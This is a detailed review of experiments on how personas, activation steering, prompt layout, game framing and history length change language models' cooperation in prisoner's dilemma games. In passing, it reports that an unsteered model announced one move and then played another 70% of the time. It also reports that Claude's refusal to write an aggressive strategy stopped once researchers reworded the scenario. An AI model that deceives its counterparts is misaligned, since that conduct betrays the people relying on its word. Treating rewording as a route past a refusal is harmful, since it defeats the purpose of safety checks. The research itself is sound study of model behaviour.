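In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) used backstories for 20 characters. One is a 28-year-old car salesman in Lisbon who lives on commission and always thinks about his own financial gain. Another is a primary school teacher for whom keeping her word matters most. The game has the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, with the moves named Split (cooperate) and Steal (defect), and the players exchange a few sentences before each choice. The researchers ran the experiment in European Portuguese because they plan a follow-up with people in Portugal.

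The four models playing the characters were Ministral 3 3B from Mistral, Phi-4 14B from Microsoft, and Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B from Google. Each played every character at two temperatures, for a total of 160 sessions of 15 rounds. Their opponent was always GPT-4.1 mini, which was told to converse naturally and wasn't given a strategy.

Both players chose Split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Phi-4 and Ministral chose Split in every round of most sessions, at both temperatures. The two Gemma models varied much more. At the lower temperature, Gemma 3's sessions most often resembled Win-Stay Lose-Shift, Grim Trigger or constant cooperation. At the higher temperature, they most often resembled Tit-for-Tat or constant cooperation.

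These labels can be misleading. The classifier checks for constant cooperation first, so a Tit-for-Tat player whose opponent never steals counts as "Always Split". Phi-4 and Ministral may therefore be less forgiving than they look. The published rule for Grim Trigger is also flawed. It requires a player to steal in every round after some steal by the opponent, but if that steal comes in round 15, there are no later rounds to check. A player who opened with Split and stole only once would then count as Grim Trigger.

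To compare characters, Leon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rate them on the Big Five and then sorted them into five groups.

| Group | Characters | How they played |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial (high agreeableness) | 5 | Among the most cooperative |
| Principled (high conscientiousness) | 3 | Among the most cooperative |
| Reactive (high neuroticism) | 5 | Mostly cooperative, with some exploitation |
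| Self-Interested (low agreeableness) | 5 | Mostly cooperative, with more stealing |
| Analytical (high openness) | 2 | Fewest mutual Splits, most exploitation |

Surprisingly, the Analytical characters exploited their opponent more than the Self-Interested ones did, but the Analytical group consists of one emotionally detached woman and one man who loves risk. Their results come from 16 sessions, so the finding may be due to those two descriptions rather than openness.

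Every model played every character, so the design could show whether a persona affects Phi-4 and Gemma differently. But the comparison of groups pools the four models, and there was no run without a persona. Leon and colleagues acknowledge that the models' strong tendency to cooperate makes the effect of the personas harder to isolate. If Phi-4 and Ministral nearly always cooperate when playing a pushy car salesman, that persona has little effect on them in this game, and most of the differences between groups probably come from the Gemma models.

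### One prompt to play as a human

Some researchers hope to use language models in place of human participants, so they tell the models to play as a person. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* gave Falcon 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi Mini MoE and Qwen 2.5 7B the same prompt. The prompt describes the player as "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies", who may use a mixed strategy, and tells the player to maximise its total points over 100 rounds. The moves were called Blue and Yellow, and a lone defector earned 4 points instead of the usual 5.

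In one condition, the model had the same partner throughout and saw the history of their play. In the other, the prompt said the partner would change between rounds, and the model played against an opponent with no memory. The comparison figures come from an earlier experiment in which people played 100 rounds under similar conditions.

| Player | Cooperation, same partner | Cooperation, changing partners | Points, same partner | Points, changing partners |
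|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% | 212 | 157 |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 300 | 300 |
| Falcon | Above 87% | Above 87% | 293 | 285 |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% | 289 | 270 |
| Phi | 28.0% | 50.0% | 177 | 248 |

Llama scored 240 points with the same partner and 233 with changing partners, and it cooperated more than people did for most of the game.

The models' cooperation rates differed from each other and from people's. When partners stayed the same, the models' rates ranged from 28% to 100%. People cooperated about half as often when their partners changed, which makes sense, since a stranger can't reward or punish them later. Gemma's rate fell by only 5 points, Qwen's didn't change, and Llama's and Phi's rose. Phi's 28.0% with the same partner is almost identical to people's rate when their partners changed. The paper nevertheless calls it relatively close to people's rate with the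 same partner, although the two are 28 points apart.

Every run included the human role as well as the goal, so the study can't isolate the role's effect either. The paper leaves independent repeats to future work, so the results seem to come from a single game per model and condition.

### Comparing models with people in other ways

In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) tested two of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with no persona. They also tested Mistral 7B. Their human data came from more than 500 people who had played one-round games with 121 different sets of payoffs, 25 of which make a prisoner's dilemma.

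People cooperated 48.0% of the time, Llama 40.2%, Qwen 56.8% and Mistral 72.2%. Llama and Qwen were about equally far from the human average, but Llama cooperated in much the same games as people did, while Qwen's choices followed the Nash equilibrium.

Llama resembled people only when the researchers led it through a series of reasoning steps and used Qwen to discard answers with faulty logic. When they asked for just the label of a move, its choices looked almost random. The study with the human role asked for a single letter, which may be one reason its models were so unlike people. The difference in answer format may also help explain why Qwen went from following the Nash equilibrium to cooperating in every round, although the role and the repetition changed too.

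In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) told nine open-weight models that they were volunteers in a social experiment and that their neighbours were human. Hundreds of copies of the same model then played on a network, each choosing one move per round against all its neighbours. The models differed markedly, and Qwen 3 32B cooperated most. Versions of Llama that others had modified to weaken its alignment training played differently from the originals. This suggests that post-training affects cooperation, though the modifications may have changed other things too.

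Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its average was the closest to the human one, so some of the match comes from selection. On a network where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated 36.8% of the time on average and Llama 4 29.1%. Individual cooperation rates varied much less among copies of Llama 4 (standard deviation 7 points) than among people (17 points). Adding a backstory that made the player a high school student, gave it a gender, or both, changed little. The study therefore tests the effect of adding these details, but not the effect of the volunteer role, which every run included.

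Qwen models didn't play consistently across these experiments. They were the most cooperative models in the two studies that assigned a human role, but the least cooperative of the three models in Qiu's study. The experiments used different games and Qwen models of different sizes and generations.

### Changing a model's activations instead of its prompt

A persona prompt works only through the model's reading of the words. Researchers can also leave the prompt alone and change the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next as it processes text. They record the activations while the model gives answers that show a trait and answers that don't, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector, x, that points towards the trait. During the game, they add a multiple of it to the activations a:

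new activations = a + βx

A positive β pushes the model towards the trait and a negative one pushes it away.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered Qwen 2.5 7B, the only model they tested. They built a vector for altruism from the model's answers to 50 moral dilemmas under five altruistic and five non-altruistic instructions. In the dictator game, the model gave away an average of $15 of its $100 without steering and $55 with a steering strength (β) of 3. Much stronger steering made the answers less coherent, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

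Steering sometimes changed the model's writing more than its behavior. Sun and Zhang also built a vector for forgiveness and used it in a game where the model decides how much money to entrust to a partner who has betrayed it before. As β rose, another model rated the steered model's answers as more forgiving, but the steered model entrusted less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. An experimenter who judged a persona by a model's explanations could therefore get the direction of its effect wrong.

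In the same study, altruistic instructions in the prompt moved the activations along the altruism vector, while self-interested instructions left them about where they were with no instruction. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that it may not represent selfishness as simply the opposite of altruism. Phelps and Russell found the reverse with GPT-3.5, whose cooperation changed more under a selfish role than under a cooperative one.

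In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) built a steering vector for each of the Big Five traits and used them to steer Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, in ten-round prisoner's dilemma games against scripted opponents. The payoffs were years in prison, and the prompt stated that fewer years are better, which guards against the misreading that may have affected Han and colleagues' results.

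Steering towards agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness reduced the median rate of unprovoked defection to zero. Agreeableness had the largest effect on how the model reacted to defection.

| Median rate for Mistral Nemo | Not steered | Steered towards agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Defects after a random player defects | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Cooperates once a random player returns to cooperation | 0.00 | 0.75 |
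| Cooperates with a player that always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |

Ong and colleagues call the second row forgiveness, but that row measures a response to renewed cooperation. If forgiveness means cooperating right after a defection, it equals 1 minus the rate in the first row, and it also rose from 0 to 0.75.

As the last row shows, an agreeable Mistral Nemo kept cooperating in almost half the rounds against an opponent that never did. It received five years instead of three in each of those rounds. When Ong and colleagues steered both players towards agreeableness, the pair served 60% fewer years in total than an unsteered pair. But players steered towards agreeableness or conscientiousness consistently did worst on their individual sentences. These two traits also made the model more honest. In some games, players announced a move beforehand, and the unsteered model then played a different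 one 70% of the time. Steering towards agreeableness reduced that to 0% against an altruistic opponent and 10% against a selfish one.

The study also includes Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but only in a preliminary test without steering, where their median cooperation rates were 70% and 10%. It therefore can't show whether the three models respond alike to the same trait.

Steering all three models with the same β wouldn't be enough to find out. Researchers build each vector from a model's own activations, so a strength of 3.5 might have a small effect on one model and an extreme effect on another. The vectors also come from each model's responses to instructions, so they depend on how that model interprets words such as "agreeable". Because the method requires access to activations, outsiders can't use it to compare Claude, GPT and Gemini.

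## Checking whether the wording or the persona changed the play

A persona's wording and layout can change how a model plays, and so can the rest of the prompt, which describes the game, names the moves and reports earlier rounds. An experimenter who doesn't check these may credit the persona with an effect that comes from something else. Some of these effects are larger than those of most personas. In Han and colleagues' experiment, switching Claude Haiku 4.5 from "You are selfish" to "You are cooperative" raised its cooperation by about 21 points with the larger penalties. In another 2026 experiment, rewriting a persona from prose into a bullet list lowered the same model's cooperation by more than 75 points.

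### Does the model understand the game?

Almost any sequence of moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could be a deliberate strategy, so the moves alone can't show whether a model has understood the rules. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) therefore questioned the models directly, testing Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In every round of three 100-round games, they asked about the rules (the lowest payoff a player can get), the history (what a player did in round 5) and the current state (how many points a player has). The models answered most types of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time.

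They reached that accuracy by revising the prompt until Llama 2 did well, and the final version also worked for the other two models. Llama 2 did much worse on questions about move counts and point totals when an earlier version left it to work them out itself. Stating the totals in the prompt fixed the problem.

These questions test whether a model can read the payoffs, but not whether it can tell which payoffs are better for it. A model could name the highest number in a table of penalties and still treat it as the best result, which may have happened in Han and colleagues' experiment. Asking "Which of these two results is better for you?" in the same language as the prompt would test for that mistake.

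Fontana and colleagues then had each model play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and repeated each game 100 times. They prompted the models to get as many points as possible in the long run. None of the three models tended to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people usually are, and they forgave readily as long as the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated.

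With the same prompt, Llama 2 played more like OpenAI's model than like Llama 3, its successor from Meta. The comprehension results make it less likely that Llama 3 misread the rules. Its play was closer to the best reply. An opponent that moves at random can't be influenced, so defecting earns more in every round.

### One persona in three layouts

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues tested whether a persona's layout matters. They described a strategic player, who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit, as prose, as a bullet list and as a two-column table. DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 played ten-round games with the usual payoffs, with 30 runs per condition and a temperature of 0.3. Each model faced either a copy with the same persona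 in the same layout or one of four scripts: Tit-for-Tat, Always Cooperate, Always Defect and a random player.

When the models played copies of themselves, cooperation differed between layouts by about 76 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 77 for Claude, 36 for Gemini and 1 for DeepSeek. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, an October follow-up by the same researchers, reports each change in percentage points, with its direction.

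| Model, playing a copy | Prose to bullets | Prose to table | Bullets to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the persona written as prose, 97.0% with the table and 23.0% with the bullets. Claude also cooperated least with the bullets, but Gemini's cooperation was about equally low with the bullets and the table. The May figure of 1 point for DeepSeek is the gap between prose and bullets only. DeepSeek's largest gap was 7.7 points, between prose and the table.

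### The same layouts against scripted opponents

The layouts had quite different effects on cooperation against the scripts. The next table shows how much cooperation differed between each pair of layouts, averaged over the four scripts. The averages use absolute differences, so a rise against one script and a fall against another don't cancel out.

| Model, playing scripts | Prose and bullets | Prose and table | Bullets and table |
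|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 58.9 | 31.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 42.9 | 24.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 7.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

For GPT-5.2, prose and the table differed by 1 point against a copy of itself but by 59 points against scripts. Switching from prose to bullets seemed to have almost no effect on DeepSeek when it played a copy of itself, but against scripts the switch changed DeepSeek's play more than Gemini's.

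GPT-5.2's games against Always Cooperate are the clearest example. The table persona earned 2.00 points per round more than the prose persona. Defecting against this script earns 5 points per round and cooperating earns 3, so GPT-5.2 must always have defected with the table persona and always cooperated with the prose persona. The table persona earned 1.46 points per round more than the bullet persona, so GPT-5.2 cooperated about 73% of the time with bullets. The table made GPT-5.2 the most exploitative player against this script, but one of the most cooperative against its own copy.

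*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* attributes the difference between the two settings to interaction, because two models that react to each other can magnify or dampen a small initial difference. That is plausible, but the prompts also differed. The prompt described a scripted opponent as following a fixed policy, and a copy as a model with the same prompt framing. A strategic player has good reason to exploit a fixed policy and cooperate with a player that is likely to reason as it does, so that one sentence in the prompt may explain some of the difference.

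### Do the three versions mean the same thing?

The researchers may have changed the persona's meaning as well as its layout. Readers can check this by comparing the wording of the versions.

| Prose | Bullets and table | Label in the table |
|---|---|---|
| "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" | "Maximize your long-term payoff" | Goal |
| "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns" | "Study opponent for exploitable patterns" | Observation focus |
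| "adjust your strategy to gain advantage" | "Adjust strategy to gain advantage" | Strategy |
| "while staying competitive" | "Stay strategic and competitive" | Style |

The objection has some merit for the prose and bullet versions. Staying competitive is a condition on another instruction in the prose version but a separate instruction in the bullet list, where it has the same weight as the long-term payoff. A model could reasonably read the bullets as a more aggressive persona.

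The bullets and the table use the same four phrases word for word, so rewording can't explain why the table raised cooperation by 74 points for GPT-5.2 and 63 points for Claude when each played copies of itself. The table adds only column headings and labels. The labels may have helped, since they present the long-term payoff as the goal and competitiveness as only a matter of style.

Gemini, by contrast, played almost identically with the bullets and the table but cooperated about 36 points less with both than with the prose, so it may have responded to the rewording rather than the layout. The experiment may therefore have measured sensitivity to format in two models and to phrasing in Gemini.

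Ye and colleagues wrote only one version of the persona in each layout, so they can't separate the effect of bullet lists in general from the effect of this particular list. It would help to write several paraphrases in each layout and to ask people who haven't seen the results whether the versions mean the same thing. Even if the versions differ slightly in meaning, a researcher could easily treat them as interchangeable, and the models from the four labs didn't all respond to the differences in the same way.

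### What layout does to a comparison between labs

Two labs' models can look alike with one layout and different with another. With bullets, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 23% of rounds against a copy of itself, and Claude in at most 22%, since its rate had fallen by 77.7 points. An experimenter who used only bullets might conclude that the strategic persona makes both models uncooperative. With the table, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 97% of rounds and Claude in at most 86%, a gap of at least 11 points.

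The persona's layout can even change which model cooperates more. If GPT-5.2 and Gemini had cooperated equally often with the prose persona, GPT-5.2 would be about 35 points ahead with the table, and Gemini would be about 40 points ahead with the bullets. Their actual rates with the prose persona may differ, but the gap between the models still shifts by 74 points between the table and the bullets.

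Some persona effects in the earlier sections may still be real, because a layout could shift play under a cooperative and a selfish persona by the same amount and leave the persona effect unchanged. Ye and colleagues tested one persona and ran no condition without it, so they can't show whether layout changes the persona effect. To find out, an experimenter would have to write both personas in every layout and check whether the effect keeps its sign and roughly its size across layouts.

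They do propose a procedure for judging such results, called an audit card. Researchers state their claim, list the features of the prompt they will vary, and decide before seeing the results how much the results can change before the claim no longer holds. If a feature that should be irrelevant overturns the claim, they label the claim "implementation-sensitive". In the October paper, the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably gets this label because it depends on the persona's layout.

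### The names of the moves and the story around them

Models can also favour a move because of its name or its place in the list. Randomising both, as Affonso did, keeps such a preference out of the average, but the average alone doesn't show which models have the preference or how strong it is.

An experimenter needs to report the conditions separately to show how much the wording or the order of the moves changed the play. If a model cooperates 70% of the time when the cooperative move comes first and 50% when it comes second, its 60% average does not show the 20-point difference. None of the persona experiments described so far reports this comparison for models from several labs. Ye and colleagues' main prompts always called the moves Cooperate and Defect and always listed Cooperate first. A model biased toward the friendlier word or the first option would have looked more cooperative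 in every layout.

The description of the game matters as well. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure versus contextual framing* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) compared the influence of a game's structure with that of the story around it, and Ye and colleagues cite it as a reason to test framing. Ye and colleagues kept the prose persona and the payoffs fixed and described the game in three ways. The standard version named the prisoner's dilemma and its moves. The moralised version had players choose between cooperating "fairly" and exploiting the other person. The risk version described cooperation as safer but vulnerable, and defection as riskier but potentially more rewarding.

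When the models played copies of themselves, the moralised version raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points compared with the standard one. It raised DeepSeek's by 2.2 points and Claude's by less than 1. Gemini's fell by 9 points, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The risk version lowered DeepSeek's cooperation by 6.7 points and raised Claude's by 3.3, with no significant effect on the other two. The May paper, which focuses on GPT-5.2, reports that moral language consistently increased cooperation, but that doesn't hold for all four models.

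The risk version is also not a neutral rewording, because it presents cooperation as the safer move when defection is safer. A player who defects always gets at least 1 point, while one who cooperates can get 0. A model that cooperates more under this description may just be relying on its false claim about risk.

The experiment also includes an unplanned test of wording. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose persona in the layout test. With the same persona in the framing test, it can't have cooperated in more than 80.7% of rounds under the standard description, because the moralised version raised cooperation by 19.3 percentage points. The standard description also told the model to maximise its total points, which the basic prompt does not. That may explain the drop of at least 17 percentage points, though the two descriptions differ in other ways too.

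### How much history the model sees

An experimenter also has to decide how many earlier rounds to show the model. Fontana and colleagues chose a number by testing different windows against Always Defect. They reasoned that a model with enough history should recognise the pattern and defect too. The test is sensible, but it tunes the window to a single opponent.

*The Memory Curse* varies the number of previous rounds shown in the prompt much more widely, from 0 to 80. Seven open-weight models played copies of themselves in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for up to 500 rounds, and the researchers ran each setting three times. Cooperation fell as the history got longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other 10, it stayed at 95% or more at every length.

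In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of rounds when it was shown the last two rounds and in 20.6% when it was shown the last 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B kept cooperating, as did models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The paper is inconsistent about Mistral 7B, which it lists among the steady cooperators in this game but later describes as declining in all four. With a short history, a researcher would probably conclude that these models play alike, but with a long one, GPT-OSS-20B would look different from the others, including OpenAI's larger model.

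The paper's explanation is that an occasional stray defection provokes retaliation, and the record of both stays in the prompt for many rounds. A player that defects whenever it can see a past defection will cooperate again after two clean rounds if it sees two rounds, but only after 80 if it sees 80. On this account, the longer window makes each punishment last longer without changing the player's rule.

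When the researchers replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, much of the cooperation returned, so prompt length can't be the only cause of the drop. But any player that reciprocates should cooperate after reading about 80 friendly rounds, so this result doesn't show that the models handle long histories badly.

Written reasoning seems to make the decline in cooperation worse, since removing it often reduced the decline. The researchers also trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about future rounds from a different game, the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation then rose by 15 to 79 points, depending on the game. They selected the examples for their reasoning, not for the move, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the training may partly have taught the model to cooperate.

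These models were given a goal, not contrasting personas, so it's unknown whether a persona would speed up the decline or prevent it. This is a reason for caution in comparing Pal and colleagues' results, which mostly rely on one round of history, with those of Payne and Alloui-Cros, who showed models up to 20 rounds.

The format of the history seems to matter less than its length. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* compares histories written as tables or as sentences, with or without running totals. The largest difference in cooperation between any two versions was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude, 13.8 for Gemini and 1.0 for DeepSeek. Only GPT-5.2's difference was statistically significant. Gemini's was larger, so 30 runs may be too few to tell whether format affects its cooperation.

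### Answers the program can't read

Sometimes a model refuses to play, or answers in a form the experimenter's program can't interpret. Ye and colleagues gave the model one more try and then recorded a defection. Phelps and Russell left such games out of their averages. Both choices can distort the measured effect of a persona if the persona changes how often the model gives a usable answer.

Phelps and Russell's experiments lost 15% of the control games but only 4% of those with the cooperative persona. Suppose a model cooperates in 60% of its readable answers in both conditions, and individual answers are unreadable at those same rates. If the experimenter records unreadable answers as defections, the cooperation rates become 51% and 57.6%. The cooperative persona then seems to raise cooperation by almost 7 points, when it has only made the model more likely to give a readable answer. In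 a live game, the error can grow, because an opponent such as Tit-for-Tat will retaliate against the recorded defection.

Leaving out the failures avoids this problem but can bias the results. If a model refuses mainly when a persona asks it to exploit someone, the remaining games overrepresent the times it was willing to. The safest course is to report the failure rate for every model and condition, and to calculate the persona effect with and without the failures.

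### A short checklist

Running every check in every combination takes many games. Two personas in three layouts, with two orders of the moves and two lengths of history, make 24 conditions per model, or 720 games at 30 runs each. Ye and colleagues suggest matching the effort to the claim, so an exploratory result needs fewer checks than a general statement about how language models behave. An experimenter can also draw the surface details at random for each game, as Phelps and Russell did, and keep separate conditions for the features most likely to matter.

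| Check | Result that makes it necessary |
|---|---|
| Ask the model about the payoffs, including which outcomes are better for it | Llama 2 miscounted points until the prompt stated the totals, and some of Han and colleagues' models may have treated penalties as rewards |
| Swap the names and order of the moves, and report each version | Pal and colleagues' fixed labels and order can't rule out a bias towards L or the first option |
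| Write each persona in several layouts, using the same phrases | GPT-5.2 cooperated in 23% of rounds with bullets and 97% with a table |
| Use both scripts and copies as opponents, and describe them to the model in the same way | GPT-5.2's table persona always exploited an unconditional cooperator but almost always cooperated with its copy |
| Describe the game in more than one way | Moral language raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points and Claude's by less than 1 |
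| Test a short and a long history | GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92% to 21% as the visible history grew from 2 to 80 rounds |
| Report unreadable answers by model and persona | Phelps and Russell had to exclude 15% of control games but only 4% of those with a cooperative persona |

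## Assigned attitudes when models from different labs meet

In most of the experiments so far, a model chose its moves one at a time. Researchers can also ask it to write a complete strategy before the game starts and have a program play that strategy. The model never sees a move, so it can't misread the history or give an unreadable answer halfway through, and researchers can read the strategy before using it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, chose this method partly because models that pick single moves can miss patterns as simple as an opponent copying their moves.

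The method also changes what an assigned disposition means. "You are selfish" gives the model a trait, while "write an aggressive strategy" has it design an aggressive player. The strategy it writes shows what it treats as aggressive play, which may differ from how it would play if given an aggressive persona.

### Three attitudes and three ways of asking

Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each strategy had to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. The researchers asked in three styles:

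- Default explains the game and asks for a strategy with the given attitude.
- Refine then has the model criticise its own strategy and rewrite it.
- Prose describes a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, without any game theory. The model writes a plan and afterwards adapts it to the game.

Each model wrote 25 strategies for every combination of attitude and style. GPT-4o turned all of them into Python, so differences in the two models' coding ability couldn't affect the comparison. One Prose scenario originally involved academics who could hide findings from a colleague, and Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. It stopped refusing when the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

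The neutral strategies played almost exactly like the cooperative ones. In both models, the two groups cooperated with each other in nearly every round. They usually opened with cooperation and then played something close to Tit-for-Tat. If the neutral attitude is a rough baseline, asking for cooperation changed play very little. With the Default prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26% to 30% of rounds and Claude's in 15% to 21%, depending on the opponent's attitude.

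### How successful attitudes spread

The researchers then put players with different attitudes into a population of 12 and applied an update rule called a Moran process:

1. Every player plays every other player. For each match, a player draws one of its attitude's 25 strategies at random.
2. Each player's fitness is its total number of points.
3. The program picks one player to copy, with probability proportional to fitness, and one player to remove, with equal probability for all. The copy replaces the removed player.
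4. The process repeats until all 12 players have the same attitude.

A run reaches an aggressive equilibrium if it ends with 12 aggressive players, and a cooperative equilibrium if it ends with 12 cooperative players. If no attitude had an advantage, each would win a share of runs equal to its starting share of players. Aggression would then win 33% of runs that start with four players of each attitude, and 67% of runs that start with eight aggressive players and two players of each other attitude.

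The average points per round under the Default prompt show how the two models differed.

| Strategy | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4o, cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, aggressive | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperative | 1.41 | 2.99 | 2.98 |

One population has eight aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral. With GPT-4o's strategies, an aggressive player's averages against the other eleven add up to 21.37, and a cooperative player's add up to 21.38. Neither has a meaningful advantage, and aggression won 66% of these runs, almost exactly its starting share. With Claude's strategies, the totals are 16.64 for an aggressive player and 20.23 for a cooperative one, and aggression won only 36% of the runs.

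So GPT-4o produced a more successful aggressor than Claude did from the same word, but only in one style of prompt. The next table gives the percentage of runs starting with eight aggressive players that ended in an aggressive equilibrium. In the noisy runs, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

| Prompt style | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, noise | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
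| Default | 66% | 36% | 59% | 41% |
| Refine | 49% | 50% | 63% | 60% |
| Prose | 35% | 41% | 60% | 61% |

Willis and colleagues ran each condition 100 times, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. The models therefore differ clearly with the Default prompt but not reliably with the other two.

Noise hurt Claude's cooperative strategies more than GPT-4o's. Under the Default prompt, the average score of Claude's cooperative strategies against each other fell from 2.99 points per round to 2.07, while GPT-4o's fell from 3.00 to 2.62. Two Tit-for-Tat players with this much noise would average 2.25, because they spend a quarter of the rounds in each of the four outcomes. GPT-4o's strategies scored above that and Claude's below it, which suggests that GPT-4o's were more forgiving. With the Prose prompt, Claude's average under noise was 2.51.

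### Four newer models

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, from May 2026, repeats the experiment with one model from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6), one from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 Mini) and two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro), using 500 runs per condition. It describes the protocol as identical, but this time each lab's model wrote the code for its own strategies, so the results don't separate coding ability from strategy.

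The first three columns of results are for populations that started with four players of each attitude and had no noise. The last two give the share of aggressive equilibria when eight of the 12 players started out aggressive.

| Model | Prompt style | Aggressive | Cooperative | Neutral | Aggressive, from 8 of 12 | Aggressive, from 8 of 12, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Default | 2% | 49% | 49% | 12% | 60% |
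| | Prose | 5% | 48% | 47% | 32% | 64% |
| | Refine | 23% | 39% | 38% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Default | 2% | 49% | 48% | 24% | 61% |
| | Prose | 24% | 47% | 30% | 65% | 77% |
| | Refine | 21% | 47% | 32% | 56% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default | 14% | 42% | 45% | 36% | 63% |
| | Prose | 19% | 43% | 38% | 60% | 70% |
| | Refine | 27% | 40% | 33% | 62% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Default | 2% | 53% | 45% | 22% | 52% |
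| | Prose | 12% | 45% | 43% | 46% | 66% |
| | Refine | 4% | 70% | 26% | 28% | 60% |

In the balanced populations, cooperative equilibria were the most common kind in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style, but they passed 50% only for GPT-5.4 Mini. Neutral equilibria were slightly more common in the other two. Since neutral strategies mostly play like cooperative ones, it is more informative that aggression ended below its 33% starting share in all 12 combinations.

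This study's figures of 77% aggressive for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70% cooperative for GPT-5.4 Mini come from very different conditions, so they exaggerate the contrast between the models. The 77% is for a noisy population that started two-thirds aggressive, so aggression rose by about 10 points. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 66% aggressive in the same condition with the same prompt style. Its 70% cooperative figure is for a balanced population without noise, where Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 47%.

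An equilibrium of aggressive strategies can be fairly peaceful, because "aggressive" refers to the instruction the model was given and not to how the strategies play. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its aggressive strategies, they were much more cooperative, and their average score against each other rose from 1.00 point per round to 2.43. When they started as the majority, they took over in 59% of runs, up from 12%. A population of these rewritten strategies would score nearly as much as a population of Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative strategies from the Prose prompt, which averaged 2.57 against each other. A population of GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies from the Default prompt would score 1.02.

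### Does the lab matter more than the generation?

The extension concludes that the outcome correlates more strongly with a model's lab than with its generation. The evidence is thin, because the four models come from three labs and only one pair shares a lab. To assess changes between generations, the extension uses the 2025 results to compare Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5.4 Mini with GPT-4o. The OpenAI comparison also pairs a small model with a full-sized one.

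Using the published tables, one can directly test how similarly any two models play by averaging the absolute difference in their shares of aggressive equilibria across the 12 conditions (three prompt styles and four populations).

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.3 points |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini | 11.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8 points |
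| Newer models from different labs, five pairs | 9.2 to 12.8 points, average 10.6 |

By this measure, moving to a new generation changed the outcome about as much as switching labs. The figures for generations are probably a little too high, because the older study had fewer runs and a different model wrote Claude's code. The two Gemini models are closer to each other than any pair from different labs. This is the best evidence for a lab effect, but it comes from a single pair.

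The extension also says that the gap between providers exceeds any shift within one lab's line of models. This is wrong for aggressive equilibria if the conditions are held fixed. With aggressive majorities and no noise, the largest gap between labs is 34 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro against GPT-5.4 Mini, with Refine), while GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini differ by 44 points with the Default prompt. The claim holds for cooperative equilibria, where the largest gaps are 31 points between labs and 23 within one.

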